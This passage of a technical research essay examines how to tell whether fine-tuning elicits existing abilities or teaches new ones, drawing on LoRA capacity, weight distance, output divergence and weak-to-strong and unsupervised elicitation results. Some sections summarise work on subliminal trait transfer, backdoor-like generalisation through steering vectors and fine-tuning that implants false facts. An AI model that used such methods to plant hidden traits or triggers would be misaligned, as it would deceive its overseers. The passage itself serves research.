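| LoRA, feed-forward (MLP) layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA, attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA, all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Vectors placed before the prompt | 36,000 | 0.19 |

Two bits per parameter is a reasonable estimate for adapters of this size, but the smallest has 12,288 parameters. Adapters of lower rank stored less per parameter, where rank is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix. An update with only 100 parameters may well hold less than 200 bits for this reason.

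These measurements also show that a contradictory prior can make a model's predictions worse than a uniform guess. The untrained base model needed 1,165 bits to encode each random sequence, compared with 704 for a uniform guess, because its prior favored ordinary text. By this measure, an adapter has stored nothing about a sequence until it has removed the excess. The reassigned people have the same kind of excess, about 3,200 bits in total, which is more than twice the novelty of the task.

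Removing that excess need not take many parameters, because one change that made the model less confident about every familiar occupation would remove most of it. Tan and colleagues found that a single parameter can have a large effect. They trained an adapter on a randomly initialised base model, whose output layer could not express confident predictions. The adapter stored 0.71 bits per parameter, which rose to 3.23 when they added one trainable number that rescaled the outputs.

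### What the controls should show

At 2 bits per parameter, 100 parameters hold 200 bits, enough for the complete answers for 67 of the 500 invented people. Guessing the rest gives an accuracy of 24 per cent, against 12.5 per cent by chance. A model could do better by storing a little about everyone, but 200 bits can't take it beyond 42 per cent. The same calculation for other counts gives:

| Trained parameters | Bits at 2 per parameter | Accuracy if it stores whole answers | Highest possible accuracy |
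|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 200 | 24% | 42% |
| 300 | 600 | 48% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% | 100% |

The shuffled names take 13.9 bits and the nonsense names 15.3, so eight parameters can store either. A task can contradict nearly all of a model's answers and still count as elicitation under this diagnostic, because the parameters only have to store the new rule, however many answers it changes.

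By this calculation, the test can separate the 15-bit tasks from the 1,500-bit ones with about 8 to 750 trained parameters. Above 750, the trained parameters can store every invented person's occupation, so success no longer rules out new learning. This upper limit depends heavily on how many bits each parameter can store. It would be about 440 parameters at 3.4 bits each, and about 7,900 at the 0.19 bits that Tan and colleagues measured for vectors placed before the prompt.

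In published results, training 5,000 parameters was enough to recover 95 per cent of a gap. That many parameters can hold 10,000 bits, more than six times the information in the invented people, so this result alone can't show that a task was elicitation. The results with 10 to 100 parameters are more informative, but even there the difference between elicitation and new learning may be modest. With 100 parameters, training on the invented people should recover between 13 and 34 per cent of the gap between chance and full accuracy, while *Quantifying Elicitation* recovered up to half for the abilities it tested.

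The shape of the curve may also help tell new learning from elicitation. If the model stores whole answers, the share of the gap it recovers on the invented people should grow in proportion to the parameter count, from 13 per cent at 100 parameters to 100 per cent at 750. The illustrative elicitation curve rises much more slowly over that range, from 50 to about 78 per cent. The prediction of proportional growth comes from counting bits, and gradient descent may not use the parameters so efficiently.

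Training may also fail to find a rule that the parameters have room to store. For example, eight random parameters might not be enough to shuffle the names of eight occupations. If the shuffled names needed 2,000 parameters, the test would fail on its negative control. An experimenter therefore has to train the model on both tasks with a series of parameter counts, perhaps 10, 30, 100 and so on up to 10,000.

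### Why the limit is lower for elicitation

Donoway and colleagues propose a related measurement, a task's EDL divided by the number of trainable parameters, and look for the value above which LoRA falls behind full fine-tuning. They report that this limit is roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter for elicitation and above 1 for new learning. *Bits That Count* uses such limits to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning.

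Elicitation has the lower limit, even though it is the easier kind of training, because the limit is a ratio of bits to trained parameters and elicitation adds very few bits. Suppose LoRA needs 1,000 parameters to match full fine-tuning on each of two tasks. If one task requires 50 bits of new information and the other 1,500, the limits are 0.05 and 1.5 bits per parameter. Donoway and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to how much information each kind of training requires. They regard the theoretical basis for the limits, and their exact values, as open questions.

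LoRA falls behind at 0.05 bits per parameter, probably because it has too few trainable parameters to steer the frozen network precisely enough to use an ability it already has. A lack of storage can't be the cause, since each parameter can hold about 2 bits. The limit for new learning is much closer to the storage capacity that Tan and colleagues measured, so in that case the adapter may be full.

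The two controls could therefore need the same number of trained parameters, even though one contains a hundred times as much information. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, the 15-bit task needs between 150 and 1,500 parameters. At 1 bit per parameter, the 1,500-bit task also needs 1,500, or fewer if the limit is higher. Bits per parameter would still separate the two, but mostly because of the difference in EDL, which depends on the optimiser.

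A larger control would restore the difference. The occupations of 20,000 invented people contain 60,000 bits, which take 30,000 parameters to store at 2 bits per parameter. With 10,000 parameters, a model could get at most about 63 per cent of them right. For the matching negative control, the experimenter can again teach the model the people's groups first, which leaves only 15 bits to learn, however many people there are. If the negative control reached nearly full accuracy with 10,000 parameters and the positive control did not, then success on a real task with 10,000 parameters would exclude new learning on the scale of 60,000 bits, but not of a few thousand bits.

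### Learning rate, placement and rank

Smaller adapters often need higher learning rates, so using one rate for every size can produce a false result. The clearest example comes from subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats and have it write number sequences. They then fine-tune a student with the same base model on the numbers alone, and the student may name the cat as its favourite animal.

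Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, reported that this effect first rises and then falls as LoRA rank increases. It peaked at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, and disappeared with full fine-tuning. The peak probably doesn't measure how many parameters a trait requires, since a preference for eagles would then require eight times as many as a preference for cats.

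Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the rise and fall to using one learning rate for all ranks, which barely changed the smallest adapters. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 training examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87 per cent of the time and a fully fine-tuned one 3 per cent. With 500,000 different examples, full fine-tuning and every rank they tested produced a strong effect, so the apparent influence of rank also depends on the amount of data.

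In the corrected result, adding parameters made the student worse at acquiring the trait. This matters for elicitation because the same base model can already act as a cat lover when prompted, so the trait was hardly new. With a penalty on large weights, a rank-256 adapter acquired the trait about as strongly as an ordinary rank-8 one. Feng and colleagues suggest that such constraints favour simple changes to the model. If so, a small adapter may draw out an existing tendency that a larger one does not, because the larger one can fit the details of the data instead. The recovered share of a gap may then fall as the parameter count rises, and a smooth logistic curve would not describe that relationship.

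The pattern may not be general. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained Qwen3-VL students, which handle images as well as text, on 100,000 number sequences. The average gain in the log-probability of the trait's answer fell only from 3.87 to 3.42 nats between ranks 8 and 256. Nief and colleagues used a different model and measure, so the results don't directly conflict.

Where the trained parameters are placed in the model can also change the result, even when their number is fixed. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tan and colleagues compared two adapters with just over 400,000 parameters each. The one on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, and the one on the attention layers stored 0.53. When they tripled the learning rate, the feed-forward adapter stored about the same as before, while the attention adapter stored nothing. If a researcher put the small updates for the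 real task in one kind of layer and those for the control in the other, the results could differ by this much even if both tasks were equally new to the model.

Training time also matters. In the experiments on the 2.2-million-parameter base, storage figures were 14 to 34 per cent lower after 16,000 steps than after 256,000. Small adapters trained on a positive control could therefore appear to have reached capacity while they are still learning. A fair test requires tuning the learning rate at each adapter size, keeping the placement fixed, and training until the score stops improving.

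### When a large update amounts to one vector

The number of trainable parameters can also greatly overstate what training did. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a model's internal activity, the same for every input. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied cases in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model act on the wider implications of its training data. In many of them, the LoRA update essentially added one steering vector that pushed the model towards a general concept. Training such a vector from scratch produced the same generalisation, even for a backdoor, where the model is supposed to change its behaviour only when a trigger appears.

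Nief and colleagues found something similar in subliminal learning. At ranks below 64, the single strongest direction of the trained update reproduced most of the effect. An adapter may therefore have millions of parameters even though the useful part of its update is much simpler. Counting trainable parameters would miss this, but a researcher can check for it by replacing the adapter with a trained steering vector and measuring how much of the gain remains.

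*Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports that trained steering vectors improved mathematics scores about as much as full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning for nearly all the models and datasets tested. LoRA closed the remaining gap in most cases. The paper presents this as evidence that the base models already had the ability to solve the problems, but that conclusion depends on its working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has.

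Counting bits doesn't establish that assumption. A steering vector with 4,000 numbers would have room for 8,000 bits at 2 bits each, far more than the invented people require. But it adds the same numbers for every person, so the frozen network would have to turn one addition into 500 unrelated changes. The vectors that Tan and colleagues placed before the prompt are also the same for every input. At their rate of 0.19 bits per parameter, 4,000 numbers would store about 760 bits, half of what is needed. Training a steering vector on the invented people would test the assumption directly.

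The shuffled names would test the opposite error. A vector that makes "chef" more likely does so for everyone, whereas the task requires "chef" for scientists and "lawyer" for chefs. Unless later layers can use the vector to swap the names, it will fail, even though the task needs only 14 bits. So a steering vector's success on a real task would be better evidence of elicitation than its failure would be of new learning.

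## Does the distance that the weights move say whether something new was learned?

Even if the weights move a long way during fine-tuning, the model may not have learned something new, because contradicting its prior, raising the learning rate or training for longer can also move them that far. Weight distance is attractive as a measurement because it needs only two saved copies of the model, from before and after fine-tuning. It measures how much a run changed the weights, whereas the number of trainable parameters only limits what the run could have changed.

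Researchers use several measures of that change. Here θ₀ stands for the weights before fine-tuning, θ₁ for the weights after, and p₀ and p₁ for the probabilities the two models give to an answer y:

| Measure | How to compute it | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Relative distance | ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖, where ‖·‖, the norm, is the square root of the sum of squares | Weights |
| Share of weights changed | Number of weights that differ by more than a small tolerance, divided by the total | Weights |
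| Effective rank | Number of independent directions that account for most of the change in a weight matrix, such as 90 per cent of its squared norm | Weights |
| Output divergence | Σ p₀(y) log₂(p₀(y)/p₁(y)), averaged over a set of prompts | Behaviour |

The output divergence in the table is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. Swapping p₀ and p₁ gives the reverse KL divergence, which usually has a different value.

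### Two counterexamples

A network's weights can move a long way while its behaviour stays exactly the same. Many networks pass each layer's output through a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. So multiplying one layer's weights and biases by c and dividing the next layer's weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) describes this kind of rescaling for single units.

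Suppose c is 2 and each layer's weights start with a norm of 10. The first layer moves by 10 and the second by 5, so the total distance is √125 = 11.2, or 79 per cent of the combined starting norm of 14.1. Every non-zero weight in both layers changes, and the change in each layer has the same rank as the layer itself. The change is therefore large by all three weight measures, but the output divergence is zero.

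Weights can also move far when a model learns little that is new. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Changing its weights from w to −w reverses every answer. This adds only one bit of new information, but the weights move a distance of ‖−w − w‖ = 2‖w‖, or 200 per cent of their starting norm. A classifier that starts with weights near zero and learns all of w from its training data moves about half as far.

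Measuring outputs instead of weights does not help. The output divergence is 6.5 bits per input if the classifier is 99 per cent confident both before and after the reversal, but only 2.3 bits for a classifier that starts undecided and becomes 99 per cent confident.

A deep network can sometimes reverse its answers with a much smaller change. A language model could swap "positive" and "negative" by exchanging two rows of its output matrix. If each row has 4,096 numbers, that changes at most 8,192 weights out of perhaps 7 billion. Gradient descent might find a similar change or might change every layer, so training on a task that contradicts the model's prior can move the weights far but doesn't have to.

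An experimenter therefore has to find out how far contradiction alone moves the weights before treating distance as evidence of learning. This requires comparing tasks that contradict the model's prior with equally novel tasks for which the model has no prior.

### True and random labels

The best evidence that distance increases with memorising comes from image networks that started from random weights. Neyshabur and colleagues trained a VGG network, a type of image classifier, on subsets of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels, until it made no errors on its training images. They computed four measures of the size of the final weights. To make the networks comparable, they adjusted each measure for the margin, the amount by which the correct label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label. All four measures were higher with random labels, and the gap widened as the training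 set grew. One would expect this if a network has to store random labels separately but can use a common rule for true ones.

Those measures describe how large the weights became, not how far they moved. In *Generalization in Deep Networks*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) measured the distance from the starting weights in networks with four hidden layers, using CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The distance increased with the proportion of wrong labels, and more steeply when the training set was larger.

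For the main MNIST comparison, they trained each network until at least 99 per cent of the images had a margin of 10 or more. A stopping rule like this is essential because, as Neyshabur and colleagues explain, a network that already classifies every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights. The final norm then mostly reflects how long training ran, so they consider it meaningless to compare unadjusted norms from different optimisation methods.

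Even with true labels, the distance that the weights moved in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments grew with the number of training examples, m, at a rate between m^0.25 and m^0.4. With ten times as many images, the weights moved about 1.8 to 2.5 times as far, although the task was still to recognise the same ten digits. If a researcher trains on 10,000 chemistry questions but only 1,000 control sentences, the weights could move twice as far in the chemistry run just because it has more examples.

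None of these networks had a prior to contradict. The results suggest that invented people should move the weights further than nonsense names, but they don't show how either would compare with shuffled names. They also may not apply to a pretrained model, which can store new facts using mechanisms it already has.

### Why most weights can appear not to change

Reinforcement learning changes a much smaller share of a language model's weights than supervised fine-tuning, which trains on given answers. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models from before and after reinforcement learning with seven algorithms. Between 68.5 and 96.0 per cent of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with only 6 to 15 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning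 model trained by reinforcement learning for more than 8,000 steps, kept 86.0 per cent of its pretrained weights.

Mukherjee and colleagues then trained the original models again, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. With one algorithm, this raised the score on the mathematics test MATH500 to 72.2 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for full training. The final weights of the two models agreed to within 0.0001. One might conclude that reinforcement learning adjusts only a small part of the network and so only elicits what the model can already do.

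In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that rounding explained the sparse updates in their own experiments. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart. If the optimiser adds 0.000001 to a weight of 0.02, the result rounds back to 0.02, and repeating the step a thousand times makes no difference. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

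Rounding could also explain why freezing the unchanged weights made so little difference, since most of them would not have moved anyway. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would produce itself. Both explanations could hold if such text leads to small updates and rounding then removes them. The share of weights changed can depend on the number format, so it is a poor measure of what the model learned.

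Ordinary rank is not informative either. Mukherjee and colleagues list it for four models, where the weight changes had between 99.2 and 99.8 per cent of the highest possible rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes with every algorithm they tried. Rank counts every direction in which the weights changed, however slightly, so a little noise is enough to make a change full rank. Effective rank ignores weak directions and may be more useful, because a single direction reproduced most of the effect in many of the adapters that Nief and colleagues studied.

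### Output divergence predicts forgetting better than weight distance

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to predict how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. In their most controlled experiment, they pretrained a small network on two tasks, classifying pictures of clothing and telling even digits from odd ones. They then fine-tuned it on the digits and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothing. For an even digit, any even number counted as correct, so the network could get full marks in many ways.

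The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that each measure explained, using a quadratic curve:

| Measure | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Output divergence (forward KL) | 96% |
| Output divergence (reverse KL) | 93% |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 34% |
| Weight change, squares weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
| Weight change, largest stretch in any direction (spectral norm) | 58% |
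| Change in internal activity, two versions | 52% and 55% |

In experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model, forward KL explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship across its models, methods and datasets. The correlation between output divergence and the drop in performance on other tasks was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27 per cent of the variation. A larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting.

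Both studies measured forgetting, and a model can forget a lot while learning very little. The digit experiment also shows that output divergence depends on more than the ability a model gains, because a trainer's choice among equally correct answers can change the divergence without changing the task. Shenfeld and colleagues tried different arbitrary choices of even or odd number as the label. The trade-off between accuracy and forgetting changed with that choice, but forgetting followed the same curve when they plotted it against divergence.

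Output divergence should fail as a measure of novelty on the occupation tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning ends at the solution with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the original model. If the original model gives the correct answer probability p, that divergence is log₂(1/p) bits, which equals the starting loss on that answer. It is about 9.5 bits per person for both the shuffled names and the reassigned people, and 3 bits for both the nonsense names and the invented people. The divergence therefore depends on whether a task contradicts the prior, and a hundredfold difference in novelty does not change it.

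Forward KL gives the same ordering and also depends heavily on when training stops. If the final model gives the required answer a probability of 99 per cent and divides the rest equally, the divergence is about 9.3 bits on the contradicting tasks and 5.3 on the others. At 99.9 per cent, the figures rise to 12.6 and 8.2 bits, though none of the model's answers change.

### How much of a weight change comes from the random seed?

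Two runs on the same task can also move the weights in very different directions. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) found evidence of this in LoRA adapters for two Qwen3-VL models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters. They trained a separate adapter for each of three ways of multiplying, such as rounding a number and then correcting the result, using 830 to 852 worked examples. They then retrained adapters for the same method with different random seeds.

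They compared two adapters by the cosine similarity of their changes to the weights, which is 1 when the changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They calculated each change as the product of the adapter's two matrices, because doubling one matrix and halving the other changes both matrices but not the product.

| Adapters compared | 30 billion parameters | 235 billion parameters |
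|---|---|---|
| Same method, different seeds | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Different methods | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Adapters for the same method resembled each other more than adapters for different methods, so the target influenced the change. But if two updates have the same length and a similarity of 0.26, their endpoints are 1.22 times as far from each other as either is from the original model. At a similarity of 0.15, that ratio is 1.31.

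A rough calculation suggests that little of the movement is specific to the task. Suppose each update is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one common to all three methods, one specific to the method and one that depends only on the seed. For the smaller model, the common part would account for about 11 per cent of the squared distance, the method-specific part for 15 per cent and the seed-dependent part for 74 per cent. For the larger model, the figures would be 4, 10 and 85 per cent.

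The distance itself doesn't necessarily vary this much between seeds, because two updates can have the same length but point in different directions. LoRA also starts from random matrices, so some of the disagreement comes from the method. In Mukherjee and colleagues' full fine-tuning experiments, about 60 per cent of the weights that changed under one seed also changed under another, compared with 37 per cent by chance. However, this overlap doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Rounding may also have increased it, because small weights have finer steps in bfloat16 and are more likely to register a change in any run.

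The multiplication adapters also show that a deliberate change to the weights can make a model worse at the task. On the smaller model, they changed whether 114 answers were correct, and 113 of those went from right to wrong. On the larger model, 117 of 121 did. An adapter that Balter and colleagues trained only on the format of the worked examples lowered accuracy much more often than it raised it.

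### A readable change need not be a new ability

Changes in a model's internal activity can reveal what it was trained on, but they don't show how much it learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact about baking. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens. They then translated the average differences into words and added them to the model's activity while it wrote. The words and the model's writing often clearly revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

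A language model that had these results and could put up to five questions to both models identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the 33 models, compared with 39 per cent when it had up to 50 questions but not the results. One of the 33 was a student model from a subliminal-learning experiment that had acquired a love of cats. Its differences translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", although the trait was hardly new to the model.

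Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When they removed the difference from the internal activity of three models, the loss on the fine-tuning data rose, and for two of the models the loss on ordinary text fell.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly weakened the traces, even with only one unrelated document for every ten about the false fact. The fine-tuning data still contained the same 40,000 documents, but the models sometimes learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no readable trace. Traces therefore seem to depend mainly on how uniform the training data is. All four occupation tasks use short sentences about people and their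 jobs, so an experimenter may find an "occupation" trace even after training on the negative controls.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour by reusing existing parts of the network. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on examples in the prompt. They then trained the models to refuse one of the two tasks. Swapping activations between prompts showed that refusal used the components that had been most important for copying.

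The same fine-tuning caused refusals to spread further in some models than in others, depending on the order of pretraining. Models trained mostly on one task early in pretraining continued to perform the task they were supposed to keep, while models trained equally on both throughout often refused that task too, at least early in fine-tuning. This difference arose from how pretraining had organised the two abilities.

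### What weight distance would have to show on the occupation tasks

None of these studies measured weight distance on tasks that contradict a model's prior and whose novelty is known, so the results described here for the four occupation tasks are predictions. A sound distance measure should be larger for the reassigned people than for the shuffled names, and larger for the invented people than for the nonsense names. It should differ much less between equally novel tasks.

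The difference in distance may be smaller than the difference in bits. If 500 unrelated facts each moved the weights equally far in perpendicular directions, the total distance would be √500, or about 22, times the distance for one fact. If distance generally grew with the square root of the number of new bits, the reassigned people, with 100 times as many bits as the shuffled names, would move the weights about 10 times as far.

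The invented people also have to move the weights further than the shuffled names, which is a harder test. Suppose the relative distances turned out as follows:

| | Contradicts the prior | No prior |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 bits | Shuffled names: 2.5% | Nonsense names: 1.0% |
| About 1,500 bits | Reassigned people: 4.0% | Invented people: 2.0% |

In this hypothetical case, distance increases with novelty in both columns, but no single cut-off separates the positive controls from the negative ones. A real task with a distance of 2.2 per cent would look like new learning compared with the no-prior tasks, but like elicitation compared with the contradicting ones. The researcher could interpret that distance only if she had also measured how strongly the real task contradicted the model's prior.

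She also needs to control the learning rate and the number of training steps. Adam, a widely used optimiser, rescales its updates so that each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, even when the gradients are small. With a learning rate of 0.00001, 1,000 steps in random directions would move a typical weight by about 0.0003. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, that is a relative distance of 1.6 per cent, even though the model has learned nothing. Doubling the learning rate would double this distance, and so would taking four times as many steps.

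Two runs that reach the same final loss may take different numbers of steps. The reassigned people take many more examples to learn than the shuffled names, so the reassigned run will take more steps to reach the same loss on new sentences about people from the training set. If both runs take the same number of steps, the shuffled run will continue long after the model has learned the names, which may enlarge its weights further. The experimenter should therefore save the weights throughout training, in 32-bit precision, and compare the distances at equal loss and at equal numbers of steps, over several seeds.

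To measure how much of the distance comes from training itself, the researcher can do a sham run, in which she trains another copy on sentences with the real people's true occupations, which the model already knows, using the same format, learning rate and number of steps. If the sham movement is perpendicular to the movement needed for learning, she can subtract the squared distances. For example, distances of 5 per cent on the reassigned people and 4 per cent in the sham run would leave √(25 − 16) = 3 per cent. If nothing remained, weight distance would add no information beyond the number of steps the model needed, which she can already read from the learning curve.

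## What happens on these tasks when the supervision is weak, random or absent?

If a model improves although its training carried almost no information about the right answers, the model must already have had that information. Researchers can therefore test for elicitation by degrading the supervision and checking whether the model still improves. On a task that contradicts the prior, the model's existing knowledge leads to wrong answers, so the gain should disappear when the supervision is degraded.

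Scores below chance complicate that prediction. On the swapped sentiment labels, training that only ruined the model's ability to judge reviews would raise its score to about 50 per cent. With the reassigned people, a model that stopped naming anyone's true occupation and guessed among the other seven would rise from near zero to 14.3 per cent. On such tasks, only a score above chance counts as a gain.

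The inference also fails if the supervision is more informative than it looks, which is often true of weak labels.

### Weak labels and the performance gap recovered

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and fine-tuned a much stronger model on its labels, which were often wrong. The strong models usually ended up more accurate than their supervisors. With labels from a GPT-2-level model and an extra loss term that favoured confident predictions, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

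They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Here the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. PGR is 0 if the strong model only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches this ceiling. The measure is still in use, and *Alignment is not solved*, an essay on the state of alignment research, names it as the way to measure progress in both weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation.

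It is tempting to read a high PGR as elicitation, because the student knows things its supervisor did not teach it. An arbitrary-assignment task shows why this can be wrong. Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each of 500 invented people to make them a baker or a lawyer. The supervisor's labels are right 75 per cent of the time, its errors are independent, and each person appears in nine training sentences. A student that minimises its loss will predict each person's labels in the proportions it has seen, so its most likely answer is the majority label. The chance that at least five of nine labels are right is

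Σₖ₌₅⁹ C(9, k) · 0.75ᵏ · 0.25⁹⁻ᵏ = 0.951

The student therefore gets 95.1 per cent of the people right. Its PGR is (0.951 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.80, although it had no information about any of them beforehand.

The labels were right only 75 per cent of the time, so each carried about 0.19 bits about the true answer. But there were 4,500 of them, so together they could carry up to about 850 bits, more than the 500 bits in the whole assignment.

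Majority voting works only on errors that vary. If the supervisor makes the same mistake about a person every time, nine labels are no better than one. These three supervisors are all right 75 per cent of the time:

| Supervisor's errors | Student's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every sentence | 95% | 0.80 |
| Always wrong about 10% of the people, independent for the rest | 89% | 0.57 |
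| Always wrong about the same 25% of the people | 75% | 0 |

With more sentences per person, the first student would approach 100 per cent, but the second could never get past 90 and the third would stay at 75.

Real weak supervisors probably make many systematic errors, since a small model tends to misjudge the same kind of question each time. A student that corrects those errors must be drawing on something other than the labels. However, a student can average out some errors even when every example is different. For example, "tedious" appears in many film reviews, and a student can learn that it is usually a bad sign even if the supervisor sometimes mislabels a review that contains it. To estimate how much averaging contributes, an experimenter could measure how often the supervisor repeats an error on reworded questions, then make errors repeat at the same rate in the control's labels.

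PGR is more useful as a diagnostic when each person appears in only one training sentence. Suppose the supervisor is again right 75 per cent of the time on the eight-occupation tasks, with 500 people. For the invented people, the student has only one label from which to learn each person's occupation, so its PGR is 0. For the shuffled names, the student already knows which people share an occupation, so it can pool about 62 labels per occupation. The majority label is then almost certain to be right, which gives a PGR close to 1.

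The reassigned people are a less clean control here. If the supervisor's wrong label for Marie Curie is often "scientist", the student's prior will make that error easier to learn than the correction. The student could then do worse than its supervisor, which would make its PGR negative.

Training time matters too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study with some experiments, finds that the main limits come from the weak model and the training objective. It advises against training the strong model so long that it overfits the weak labels. A student that memorised the supervisor's label for every sentence might no longer follow the majority, so PGR can fall with further training even though the student's prior knowledge is the same.

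### No labels at all

Removing the labels gets rid of voting on the supervisor's errors. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels D with a high score

U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − contradictions

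The sum is large when the model can predict each label yᵢ from the others, and α sets the sum's weight. The last term counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both marked correct. Without this term, the method can end up giving every example the same label.

ICM usually starts with eight random labels and then adds or revises one at a time. It shows the model the examples labelled so far, takes the model's most likely label for the next one, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it so that the search doesn't get stuck. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

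Llama 3.1 8B reached 77.0 per cent with ICM and 78.1 per cent with correct labels when judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems were correct. Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9 and 92.0 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Without any examples, the pretrained models scored 48 and 60 per cent on these tasks, respectively. On another task, identifying which of two blog posts a man had written, ICM reached 79.7 per cent and correct labels 80.5 per cent, while human judges scored about 60 per cent.

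Wen and colleagues also tested whether the models were simply robust to wrong labels. They made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had random errors, and the models did consistently worse with it. A learner that relied on averaging should have overcome random errors more easily than ICM's. The result fits elicitation better, since ICM's errors are presumably consistent with the model's existing concept of the task.

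They then built a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, and generated pairs of poems where exactly one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun". That poem was always the right choice, but the instructions only asked which poem was better. ICM with Llama 70B did no better than guessing.

This control shows that ICM doesn't pick up the right answers from some leak in the procedure. But it doesn't show what happens when a model lacks an ability, because Llama 70B can certainly tell whether a poem contains the word "sun" and lacked only the criterion. If the person might have favoured any of 10,000 common words, naming the right one takes 13.3 bits, about as many as the shuffled names take. With labels, this task would be a negative control, but unsupervised training doesn't provide even those few bits, so its failure is no evidence that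 a task requires new learning.

The method should do worse on a task that contradicts the prior than on the poems. Wen and colleagues illustrate their score with four statements: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests, and the reverse of each. Labels that call honesty and correct code harmless are coherent, but so are labels that call both harmful. The method picks the coherent set to which the model assigns the higher probability. On swapped sentiment labels, it would therefore follow the ordinary meaning of "positive" and get nearly every label wrong.

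*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) expresses this preference in bits. It treats ICM, debate and similar methods as ways of maximising coherence, which it equates with finding behaviour that has a short description under the pretrained model. A model that assigns 99 per cent probability to each true occupation can encode all 500 in about 7 bits, compared with about 4,700 for the reassigned ones. A search for short descriptions would therefore settle on the true occupations. For the shuffled names, labels can be coherent under any of the 40,320 shuffles, and nothing in the sentences favours the right one.

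Some older unsupervised methods would appear to pass the swapped-label test because of how researchers score them. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a direction in the model's internal states that separates statements from their negations. It doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so researchers commonly report whichever choice gives the better test score. That choice takes one bit of information from the test labels, and the swapped task differs from the ordinary one only by that bit.

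### Stress tests with two possible answers

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked what these methods bring out when the model has more than one coherent way to label the data. They tested prompting methods and probes, including some that learn from labels on an easier task, on Llama 3.1 models. They did not test fine-tuning. Instead of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. It repeatedly labels examples with the model's own earlier labels in the prompt.

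In one experiment, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. The experimenters picked a solution at random and added a remark that a professor agreed with its answer. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the experimenters instead added extra punctuation to one solution, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense of the text made even less difference.

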